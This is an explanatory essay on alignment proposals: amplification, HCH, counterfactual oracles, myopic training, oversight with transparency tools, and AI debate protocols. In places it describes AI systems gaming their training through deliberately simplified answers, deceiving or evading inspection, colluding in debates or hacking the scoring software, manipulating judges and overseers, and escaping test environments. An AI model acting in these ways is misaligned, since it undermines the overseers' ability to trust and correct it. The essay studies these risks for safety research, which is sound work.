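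Several readers doubted that a tree of humans would be safe. One pointed out that human society also consists only of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Another worry was that a misleading argument or a blackmail threat could corrupt one person in the tree, who would then pass it on to others. Someone also noted that HCH is trivially safe if its members are told to answer only arithmetic questions, so calling it safe means little unless you also specify how capable it is. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point. He thought real people with careful instructions would be more likely to produce an uncompetitive HCH than an unaligned one.

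A more damaging objection is that some hard questions may be solvable only by searching for a highly rated answer. The people in HCH would then have to run that search themselves, and the two versions would differ little.

Christiano also saw a big problem with imitation, according to another researcher's summary of an email discussion. Once Amp(M) becomes too capable for M to copy well, M's closest imitation may not give good results. A weak chess player who copies most of a grandmaster's moves but cannot follow up the sacrifices would do better with simpler moves of their own. Training M for approval avoids this because M can look for the best answer within its own abilities.

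The survey lists other advantages of approval-based amplification. People generally find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one, so ratings may carry more information than a distance measure. M may also come up with ideas that no human would have had, but some of its ideas may be merely convincing. If it takes a long time to discover that these are worthless, approval-based amplification will initially look much more capable than it is.

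### The counterfactual oracle

Hubinger compares the myopic model he wants to a counterfactual oracle. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn that most oracles would still have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. They propose the counterfactual oracle, which chooses each answer as if it expected nobody to read it.

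*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a subsystem that occasionally triggers an *erasure event*, which hides the oracle's answer from its users. The oracle is scored only on these hidden answers, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

Suppose investors ask for a forecast of a company's closing share price. The shares will close at 100 if nobody reads a forecast. If investors read a forecast of 100, some of them buy and the shares close at 104. If they read a forecast of 60, they panic and sell until the price falls to exactly 60.

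| Forecast | Error if investors read it | Error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts would choose 60 and cause the crash it predicted, while one scored only on hidden forecasts would choose 100.

The forecast of 100 is slightly wrong once people read it, which is a drawback of the method. For some questions, though, the user wants the forecast to turn out wrong. Someone who asks about coming dangers, for example, hopes to prevent them.

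In imitative amplification, every training example resembles an erasure event. H writes the target answer without seeing M's answer to the same question, and a program scores M's answer, so M's answer can't influence the target. In approval-based amplification, H reads M's answer before scoring it, so M may benefit from the answer's effect on H. Christiano's idea of having Hugh rate an action instead of letting Arthur take it also separates an output from its score, but Hugh still has to consider the action.

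Both versions of amplification can train with a discount rate of zero (γ = 0). Hubinger later acknowledged that people were using "myopic training" to mean different things, including training with a discount rate of zero and scoring the model without a human looking at its output. Approval-based amplification can be myopic in the first sense but not the second.

The comparison with an oracle is weak in one respect, because H sees M's answers to subquestions. In a discussion of counterfactual oracles, one reader asked whether an oracle might answer a subquestion so as to make the main answer easier to predict. Another participant replied that the oracle optimizes its performance on each question separately, so other questions don't affect its answers. This reply assumes that the oracle is myopic.

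### An imitator that makes its human easier to predict

Another reader of Hubinger's 2019 proposal thought that myopia would reduce capability too much. The reader suggested penalising a model for becoming more able to achieve its objective, to discourage it from gathering power. Hubinger agreed that myopia would be a big handicap for a system that learns people's values and acts on them. But he said that myopia makes the system more capable in imitative amplification, because a far-sighted imitator has a reason to give worse answers.

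Suppose H is again working out how to defend a network, and asks M which attacks could hit the routers. M could answer faithfully, listing a dozen attacks, close to what Amp(M) would have written. H would then write a complicated defence plan covering them all, and M would later have trouble copying such plans. Or M could simplify and name only the most common attack. H would then write a short standard plan, which M could copy easily.

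The table lists made-up errors for both answers. An error is the distance between M's answer and the answer M is supposed to copy.

| M's answer about the routers | Error now | Error later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Simplified | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A myopic model counts only its current error, so it gives the faithful answer, which has an error of 0.10, over the simplified one, which has an error of 0.15. A model that counts later errors in full simplifies instead. If later errors have weight *w*, the total weighted error is 0.10 + 0.30w for the faithful answer and 0.15 + 0.05w for the simplified one, so the model simplifies whenever *w* is above 0.2. Hubinger suggests that, in the extreme case, the model might output nothing at all, so that it has to predict only what the human would say without help.

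The weight *w* is a property of the model, not of the training procedure. If developers train M on each question separately, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018, they push it towards the faithful answer, which has the lower error on its own question. M would simplify only if it had come to minimise its total error, even when that meant slightly more error on the current question. Its developers might not notice that the answers had become less useful, because the total error in this example falls by half.

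A perfect imitator would gain nothing by doing this, because its error would already be zero on every question. Real models are always imperfect, so the problem can arise for them, and low imitation error alone does not show that a system is close to HCH in ability.

### Checking for myopia during training

Hubinger describes two ways for Amp(M) to enforce a condition such as myopia on M. In one, *intermittent oversight*, M trains for a while to copy answers produced with the help of an older, fixed version of itself. Whenever the developers replace that version with a newer one, Amp(M) inspects M using adversarial attacks and *transparency tools*, which are methods for working out what a network is computing.

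This arrangement ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as the systems M has learned to copy. M could still become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thinks it would have to find one for training to be affordable. A model that became deceptive between two inspections could also start hiding the change before the second.

*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the overseer's verdict part of training, so that oversight continues between inspections. Training reduces both M's imitation error and Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If this works, it steers M away from deception throughout training.

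The word "relaxed" refers to the adversary, the part of the system that looks for failures. An ordinary adversary has to produce an actual input on which M misbehaves, and it can't do this when the input must contain the factors of RSA-2048. Following Christiano, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lets the adversary merely describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Amp(M) then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them to get a penalty:

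P(the situation comes up in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably if it does)

For example, if the two probabilities are estimated at 2% and 50%, the penalty is 0.01. The adversary looks for the description that gives the largest penalty. Nobody has the input, so Amp(M) cannot estimate the second probability by running M on it and has to rely on what it can find out about how M works.

The survey acknowledges that a model trained against its own overseer may learn to pass inspection without having the property the overseer is looking for. Hubinger replies that a model has to become non-myopic before it can become deceptive. If the overseer notices the first change and training corrects it, the overseer never has to deal with a model that is actively trying to fool it. Until a model becomes deceptive, he argues, passing inspection without the property is only ordinary overfitting, where the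 model learns the quirks of a training signal instead of what the signal is supposed to measure. He thought researchers could solve that problem.

Given this reply, the timing of detection matters a lot, because an overseer that misses the first change may soon face the kind of model Hubinger wanted it never to face. He was stating a hope about a method he had not tested on a trained model.

The overseer also contains a copy of the model it oversees, so if M has gone wrong, Amp(M) may have too. Hubinger suggests running the overseer on an older version of M that developers still trust. If the overseer finds a problem, it searches back through the saved versions for the point where the problem first appeared, and training restarts from just before that point.

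The scheme can succeed only if training can find, without too much difficulty, a capable model that is transparent enough for Amp(M) to be confident it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. An overseer can withhold approval from models it does not understand, but it eventually has to approve one, and for that it needs good evidence. He writes that the approach has little chance of working without suitable transparency methods. When he claims that myopia is relatively easy to verify, he therefore means easier than other properties, and he assumes tools that he was asking researchers to develop.

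*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines and rejects six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, including the deceptive alignment argument from Hubinger and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a system is optimised to be indistinguishable from a human, which is a fundamentally safe target, and that anyone who predicts a disaster must show that every step leading to it is plausible. If they are right, a model that imitates humans could be safe without many of Hubinger's safeguards. Their argument applies less directly to later rounds of amplification, in which M imitates a human helped by many copies of M rather than a human working alone.

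### The survey's verdicts, proposal by proposal

In the 2020 survey, Hubinger judges each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, whether a leading developer could afford the training, and whether the resulting system could do the work people want from advanced AI. He discusses myopia mainly under inner alignment, as something for the overseer to verify. Whether the overseer can verify it depends on how M learns.

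In *reward modelling*, developers train one model to predict human judgements of an agent's behaviour, then train the agent to maximise the predicted reward. In *recursive reward modelling*, an earlier agent helps the human make these judgements, so the method is a form of amplification. The reward may depend on a whole sequence of actions.

Two other proposals combine imitative amplification with reinforcement learning (RL). In both, M learns to imitate Amp(M). In the first, M also receives a reward when the human, using M's answers, does well in an environment. In the second, a separate agent, π, learns to act in the environment, and M also learns to give the human the information needed to predict π's actions. The developers then discard π and deploy only M.

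| Proposal | Kind of myopia to verify | Hubinger's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Per-step | M can judge each answer by its distance from HCH |
| Approval-based amplification | Per-step, but oversight may be weaker | Each rating is a one-step reward, but M gains by fooling the human and may hide things during inspection |
| Recursive reward modelling | Possibly only per-episode | If the reward depends on several steps, it may rule out per-step checks |
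| Imitation with an added RL reward | Doubtful | A far-sighted reward, even as part of the objective, could push M strongly away from myopia |
| Imitation alongside a separate RL agent | Per-step for M | M's extra task is only prediction, though it may be hard to predict a far-sighted agent while staying myopic |

Hubinger expects per-episode myopia to be harder to verify than per-step myopia, because it may be a much less natural way for a model to behave. He writes that if an overseer could not verify it in recursive reward modelling, somebody would need to find another condition that rules out deception. Per-episode myopia is also the only form he proposes for debate.

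He also mentions a risk if the models in recursive reward modelling lack even per-episode myopia. Each might value the tree's final output differently and try to control it, which would make the system less safe and less useful.

Giving up per-step myopia can also make a system more capable. With recursive reward modelling, a system can learn long-term strategies that a series of short-term ratings would not encourage. The method can also help with *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions contributed to a later success. The RL reward added to imitative amplification can help in similar ways. Developers could gradually reduce that reward until only imitation is left, which would make HCH the theoretical limit again. But Hubinger says it is unclear whether M would keep what it had learned from the reward.

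Training π separately keeps the far-sighted reward away from M, but π still learns from that reward. A capable and deceptive π might choose its actions to influence M's training, or escape from its test environment, before the developers discard it. Amp(M) would therefore have to oversee π as well, without being able to rely on myopia.

Plain imitative amplification avoids these complications, but it may not be capable enough. Hubinger thought imitating human language could be competitive for general decision-making and other highly cognitive work, though not for fine motor control. It would also fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. He still recommended finding out whether imitative amplification works and is safe before moving on to the alternatives.

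## What counts as a step in debate

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge's single verdict on the exchange is the reward for everything a debater said. They note that feedback in debate is about the whole game, while feedback in amplification is about each step. Hubinger's case for myopia suits a model that answers one question at a time. Researchers often list debate among the proposals that call for myopic systems too, which can wrongly suggest that a debater should optimise only its present argument.

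In a four-move debate, the verdict arrives after the last move, so the rewards for the first three moves, r₁, r₂ and r₃, are zero. The opening move gets credit γ³r₄, where γ is the discount factor and r₄ is the verdict. This equals the full verdict if γ = 1. If γ = 0, the opening move gets no credit regardless of its quality, so training can't improve it. A developer who wanted per-step myopia would have to ask the judge to score every statement separately.

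### Conceding a point to win

Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, debate whether a town should repair an old bridge for 3 million or build a new one for 6 million. Alice argues for repair and Bob for a new bridge. The scores in the table are invented.

| Move | Statement | Score for the statement alone | Credit from the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice | A repaired bridge will last 20 years and a new one 60. | 0.3 | 1 |
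| 2. Bob | Then repair costs 150,000 a year and a new bridge only 100,000. | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3. Alice | The town will move the road in 15 years, and nobody will need a bridge here after that. | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4. Bob | The town might change its plans. | 0.2 | 0 |

Alice's opening concedes Bob's best point, so it looks weak by itself. It helps her at move 3, when she shows that the extra years are worthless, and the judge declares her the winner.

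She could have opened by claiming that a repaired bridge lasts as long as a new one. A judge scoring that statement alone might give it 0.7, because it would be a strong point if it were true. Bob would then produce the engineers' report and win. If each move is scored separately with γ = 0, the false opening gets 0.7 and the honest one gets 0.3. If the final verdict determines the score, the false opening gets 0 and the honest one gets 1.

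The verdict is a crude signal, though. Bob's arithmetic at move 2 is correct and helps the judge, but it gets no credit because he lost. A debater could also plan several moves ahead to confuse the judge, and if the plan worked, the verdict would reinforce every move in it. Debate relies on the opponent to expose such plans.

Irving and colleagues also consider a variant with separate rewards for each step. A new pair of debaters speaks at every step, and the judge decides which of the two won. The Alice who speaks at step 7 then has no reason to defend a lie that another Alice told at step 2. But this makes the judge's job harder, because the judge has to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good. In the comparison with Go, the amateur would have to identify the bad moves.

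The judge in this variant reads the whole debate before scoring the pairs, so the Alice who speaks first could still get credit for how her concession turned out, even though she receives only one reward for one statement. Separate rewards do not make a debater indifferent to later moves if the judge scores each statement with hindsight.

### Agent time, world time and whole debates

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who is sceptical of myopic training in general, still counts debate as myopic. He distinguishes *agent time*, the sequence of the debaters' own arguments, from *world time*, the sequence of events in their wider environment. Debaters are myopic in world time because nobody rewards them for the debate's effects on the world, though they are not myopic in agent time, since they learn from a reward that arrives after several arguments.

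In the bridge example, the judge gives the verdict before any work on the bridge begins. If the town repairs the bridge and it collapses five years later, neither debater's reward changes.

The same idea applies to a robot, which Irving and colleagues say would need one debate for each action because it can work out an action only after taking the previous one. If each debate had four moves, 100 actions would require 400 moves but only 100 verdicts. In world time, each debate counts as one step.

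This depends on the judge ruling before later outcomes are known. Ngo expected debates about actions to benefit greatly from a judge who could refer to those outcomes, but a judge who did that would give up myopia in world time as well.

Hubinger's per-episode myopia also sets the boundary at the end of the debate, but it concerns what the trained model cares about. Such a debater may give up a point to win the current debate, but it would not lose that debate for the sake of anything later. The training procedure alone can satisfy Ngo's definition, while showing that a model meets Hubinger's requires evidence about its cognition.

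In the version of debate that Hubinger assesses, debaters can inspect each other's internal workings and win by showing the judge signs of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking. He doubts that developers can easily specify what the debaters should look for. He assumes that the first debater takes the answer most likely to win, so the second must defend the next best answer with arguments it does not believe. A ban on all deception would therefore forbid the second debater from defending its answer.

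Developers need a condition that lets a debater mislead the judge to win the current debate but not for some later purpose. Hubinger suggests per-episode myopia as a possible condition because it makes roughly that distinction, though he thinks it might be difficult to enforce. He also sees a problem with training debaters to catch deception, since they would need examples to learn from, and producing those seems to require the deceptive models that developers are trying to avoid.

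The rules determine whether the second debater has to lie. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, including the same answer, and present this as a reason for optimism because neither debater earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Their own experiment still assigns one player to lie, as do many later ones. Assigning sides makes it easy to measure whether the truth wins, but it also creates the situation that worries Hubinger.

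### If debaters cared about later debates

Irving and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game gives debaters no reason to look beyond the present debate, and their argument applies even to debaters that remember earlier ones. If Alice and Bob hold 100 debates, their wins always add up to 100, so neither can gain from a deal unless the other loses. For example, if they agreed to take turns winning, each would win 50, which is what two equally good debaters would expect anyway.

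This argument assumes that the debaters care only about winning. In *self-play*, where a model trains against itself, Alice and Bob can be copies with identical weights. If the model has come to care about something outside the debate, such as which policy a government adopts, both copies may want the same policy. Bob could then make weak objections and let Alice win with the answer they both prefer, because he would get the policy he wants even though he lost the debate.

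Per-episode myopia would prevent this kind of collusion. If Bob cared only about the present debate, he would have no reason to lose it on purpose, so he would attack Alice's answer as hard as he could.

Myopia about later debates would not prevent collusion that rewards both debaters in the current one. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also mention that a debater might hack the software so that both sides win every time. Preventing such collusion depends on keeping the game zero-sum.

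A far-sighted debater might also try to train its judge. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Suppose Alice does best with arguments full of statistics. She could use some early debates to persuade human judges to trust statistics more than they should, even if she lost a few of those debates by doing so. The model that learned from those verdicts would then favour her in thousands of later debates.

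An opponent who also cared about later debates would have a reason to resist this. A myopic Bob would object only if doing so helped him win the present debate, which depends on the judge's instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater reveals it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Exposing a long-term scheme can then help Bob win the present debate.

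### Adding amplification's feedback to a debate

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes a way to train one model with both kinds of feedback. Amp(M), the human with access to the model M, takes both sides of the debate and also judges it. A round of training goes like this:

1. The process draws a question.
2. Amp(M) writes an argument for one side, then one for the other, and so on.
3. After each argument, Amp(M) decides whether the question now has a sufficient answer. If so, the debate stops.
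4. Amp(M) decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
5. M trains on that verdict, on a penalty for signs of catastrophic behaviour, and on the distance between its own outputs and those of Amp(M).

Per-step feedback survives in the distance measure. Each time M produces an output, training can compare it with what Amp(M) would have produced for the same question, without waiting for the debate to finish. The verdict covers the whole exchange as before. If *d* is the distance for one output and *w* its weight, a simple version of the training signal for that output is

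verdict − w × d

With *w* = 0, this is the ordinary debate reward. As *w* grows, the verdict matters less. Always stopping the debate after the first argument also turns the method into pure imitative amplification. The hope expressed in the post is that debates will stop this early on their own when amplification works well, and become longer when it doesn't.

One commenter doubted that the advantages of debate would carry over. The theory of debate assumes that both players try to win, but here M plays through a human, who may not. The commenter's example was a model advising a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. For this person to play each option equally often, the model has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. Good advice then differs from good play, so training M to copy the human could conflict with training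 it to win.

The reply was that the method should mostly end up as amplification, with M and Amp(M) giving almost the same answers. This is reasonable for someone who wants HCH and uses debate to help get there, but it gives little support to the hybrid as a form of debate. As long as the verdict has any weight, M still has a reason to think several moves ahead.

### Rounds, concessions and cross-examination

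Later protocols changed how a debate reaches its verdict. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points.

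The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters make a short argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can either challenge an objection or concede it, which adds it to their own argument. The next round is about one of the challenged objections. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches its round limit. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole game.

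The judge may only have to settle one narrow claim, but the verdict determines the reward for every choice that led to that claim. A concession in the first round, for example, is not rewarded separately.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous wording by changing their account of what they meant, depending on which claim the opponent attacked. *Cross-examination* is meant to prevent this. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has to answer without knowing how the debate has gone since.

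In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It supports this by claiming five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so the total of five works only if the debater counts 5 twice. The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the two groups overlap and the total is wrong. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in the second group, so the claim of two is false.

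With ideal players, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long. But Barnes and colleagues worried that training might never settle down. A debater has to coordinate with its saved copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of it, so they thought the game might have no equilibrium. A saved copy gives only one answer, but it has to aim for a favorable final verdict, or it has no incentive to keep its side's story consistent.

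### Paying to continue

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes further changes to the rules, including one that prevents a dishonest debater from asking the same question forever. After each round, a debater who wants to continue has to give up a small part of their score, and in return can choose which claim to debate next. If neither debater is willing to give up score, the debate ends.

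Per-step myopia would make this rule useless. Suppose giving up 0.01 now would let the honest debater expose a lie and gain 0.3 at the end. A debater that looks ahead to the end of the debate would accept the loss, but one that considers only the present step would refuse, because it doesn't count the later gain. If both debaters are myopic, every debate ends after one round and the lie is not exposed.

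Barnes and Christiano also changed what the final reward measures. If debaters train only to win, they have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

They replaced wins with a scoring rule that severely punishes confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 on the honest one when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false. The average result is

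0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09

so honesty now scores higher. The reward still depends on the whole debate, but a debater can no longer improve its expected score by being overconfident.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

None of these changes solved the main problem that Barnes and Christiano reported, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters know is false, although neither knows which step is wrong.

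They show how to do this in formal logic. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim F, and picks some statement A that is equally likely to be true or false. The argument has two steps:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The first step is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. So exactly one is wrong, but someone who is unsure about A can't tell which. The debater then defends each step the same way, using a new statement for each. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps and still only one error.

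An honest opponent can do little except pick a path at random, which leads to the error once in 1,024 debates. In the other 1,023, the judge looks at the last step and finds nothing wrong. Judging each step separately would hardly help, because the dishonest argument would get full marks on 1,023 of its steps, for an average above 0.999, compared with 1 for a completely honest argument. Lengthening or shortening the horizon does not help the judge locate the error.

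Logic puzzles might be easy to recognise and exclude, but Barnes and Christiano could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had about 30 claims each and were less than half complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a small claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

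They believed the problem might limit amplification too. Barnes later explained that the equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. Someone reading the final answer can't always tell this from a good split without checking the whole tree, so amplification's shorter steps give it no obvious advantage here.

### Debaters with limited computing power

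The earlier theoretical results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find an error if one existed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) asks what an honest debater can do with limited time. In a presentation of the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said it was motivated by the idea that verifying a solution is easier than finding one.

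They describe the judge as a program V that reads a question x and the messages *a* and *b* from the two debaters, then accepts or rejects. The expected payoffs are

first debater: P[V(x, a, b) = 1]

second debater: 1 − P[V(x, a, b) = 1]

If V accepts with probability 0.8, the first debater gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.2. As in 2018, each debater gets one payoff for the whole game, no matter how many messages they exchange. The theory now guarantees that, for questions such a protocol can decide, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff whatever its opponent does, even if its own computing time is limited.

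This doesn't cover every case that worried Barnes and Christiano. The honest debater still needs a winning strategy it can carry out within its time limit. An expert who knows from experience that a claim is false may have no such strategy, because winning would require finding the error in an argument designed to hide it.

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then disputes the estimate for one of these smaller claims, and the debate continues on that claim. Under this protocol, the honest debater no longer has to find the error.

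RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes, shows why this might help. A dishonest prover could argue that it has no factors by claiming there are none below some number X and none above it. Nobody knows which claim is false. The estimator can still give the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second no chance if the first is true. Both estimates are sensible, and the prover would have to know where the factors are to show that either is wrong. The prover splits the claim before seeing the estimates and chooses which estimate to dispute after seeing them, so the value of its early moves depends on later ones.

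*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. It relies on a new protocol of this kind. They believe the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, but only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much, an assumption called *stability*. This rules out some long arguments. For example, if a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps to all be true, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability to about 37%.

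Buhl and colleagues also require human judgements to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up, and a better protocol can't ensure this by itself.

### What experiments have rewarded

The 2018 paper includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image and each names a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. After four or six pixels, the judge decides which of the two digits is more likely, and the players receive no reward until then.

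| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change digit | Honest player wins, liar names digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit at the start made lying much harder because it ruled out some later moves, as Alice's opening did in the bridge debate.

The players in this experiment were untrained and looked as far ahead as the game allowed. They chose each pixel with a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations, each running to a point where the judge could evaluate it. The results show that honesty can have an advantage when both players plan for the verdict, at least with a simple judge and players who can't lie about the pixels themselves. Irving and colleagues did not compare these players with ones that chose whichever pixel helped most immediately,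 so the results don't show how much looking ahead contributed.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when language models were trained to win debates against themselves. This experiment is more relevant to the original proposal than the digit game because the debaters learned from winning and used language. But the judges' improved accuracy doesn't show whether a trained debater also cares about what happens after the debate.

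The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* raises a more basic problem with the training signal. Early in training, or on hard questions, both debaters may be wrong, and researchers have done little work on which of two wrong answers a judge should prefer if the model is to improve. The speaker expects this can be solved, though it may take a lot of human effort and computing power. One side has to win a zero-sum debate, so when both are wrong, the verdict would reinforce a whole series of moves in defence of a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues had a related worry, that judges might reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but not a slightly dishonest debater to a very dishonest one. A model that starts out dishonest might then get no reward for becoming less so.

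## Whether scoring each step by itself makes training safer

Debaters learn from one verdict on a whole exchange, while amplification scores each answer separately. In a 2020 essay, Ngo argued that for agents that act in the world, scoring each step separately has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. His argument was about training that ignores later rewards (γ = 0), regardless of how the trained model thinks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that such training need not produce a model that thinks myopically, but disagreed with Ngo about whether it gives the model better incentives.

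### What the overseer has to predict

Suppose an agent sends an email for its user, and the overseer can't tell whether the email was good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward or punish the agent then. With a discount factor of γ = 0, that later reward would not count towards the email, so the overseer has to rate it straight away, which means predicting the reply.

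Ngo thinks scoring each step by itself is a severe handicap. A short program can check who won a game of Go, and training can use the results to identify which moves helped. To rate each move, an overseer would have had to understand its merits before the system learned to play it. Ngo estimates that this would have delayed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by years or decades. People also find it easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft. The overseer in per-step training must therefore be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

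Ngo counts an agent's thoughts as part of its actions, and he expects later evidence to help the overseer rate them too. A manipulative plan is bad whatever happens next, but the overseer may only recognize it later. If the agent's plan changes a lot once the overseer starts paying closer attention, the original plan was probably manipulative, and the overseer would want to punish it retroactively.

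He concedes that the handicap is smaller in some cases. Feedback on a decades-long plan has to involve forecasts anyway, because nobody can wait decades to see how it turns out. Direct ratings would also look better if learning algorithms were bad at tracing a late reward back to the action that earned it. And his arguments apply less to systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories, and much of the work people want from HCH is of this kind.

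Shah agreed that per-step approval would be a handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But someone has to predict an action's long-run effects, because no one can wait 100 years before giving feedback on it. If the agent makes the predictions, its overseers have to trust that it chooses actions by what they consider good, and Shah did not know a good way to establish that trust. With approval, the human makes the predictions, possibly with the agent's help.

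### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's next argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action *a* in state *s*, where a state is the situation the agent is in. An *optimal Q-function* also assigns a number to each action in each state: the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ngo points out that any approval function M is the optimal Q-function for the reward

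R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

Suppose an email has an approval of 0.9, the best action at the next step has an approval of 0.8, and γ = 0.9. The reward for the email is then 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18. A far-sighted agent adds the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 it expects from acting well afterwards, for a total of 0.9, which equals the original approval.

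The table uses invented numbers to compare this clear email with an ingratiating one. The overseer likes the ingratiating email slightly less, but it raises the next rating.

| Email | Approval now | Best approval next | Sum of approvals, with γ = 0.9 | Converted reward | Converted reward plus discounted future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Ingratiating | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.70 | −0.10 | 0.80 |

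An agent that added up its approval ratings would send the ingratiating email. The conversion prevents this by subtracting what the agent would gain from reaching a state with high ratings. It also prevents double counting. Approval for an action already includes the benefits the overseer expects later, so an agent that summed approvals would be rewarded for the same expected benefit at several steps. Such an agent might keep returning to a promising position without ever using it.

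Ngo concludes that setting γ to zero does not by itself rule out any behaviour. An agent that plans ahead to earn R would do equally well by planning ahead to earn M. If a reward for collecting berries leads an agent to seize land and tools, an overseer who approves of each action according to how many berries it will lead to also teaches the agent to seize land and tools.

Shah accepted the formula but saw no reason to use it, because an overseer giving approval has already worked out how much each action matters, and an agent trained on the converted reward has to work it out again. Ngo agreed that the myopic version would learn better if the conversion were the only change. He thought far-sighted training becomes useful when an overseer such as HCH notices that an earlier rating was wrong and adds a reward to correct it.

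Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thought the formula proved too much. Suppose an agent gives every action a random score the first time it comes up, and always takes the action with the highest score. The formula can convert those scores into a reward too, but nobody would infer that the agent wants power. An argument about approval therefore has to use facts about how the overseer decides what to approve. This seems right. The formula shows that γ = 0 can't be what makes approval safe, but it doesn't show that the approval people would actually give is as dangerous as the rewards they would write.

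### An overseer swayed by its own forecast

The best-known argument for myopic training is that it removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the overseer over several steps. Ngo finds it somewhat persuasive, but thinks that an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent brings the problem back.

He imagines training a system to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that it can't manipulate anyone in a single paragraph. The system plans a good novel that also contains a lot of propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to know where the book is going, so it predicts the remaining paragraphs and reads the prediction. The propaganda in the prediction influences the overseer to rate the first paragraph slightly higher. Training has then reinforced a plan to manipulate the overseer, even though each paragraph was rated separately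 and γ was zero throughout.

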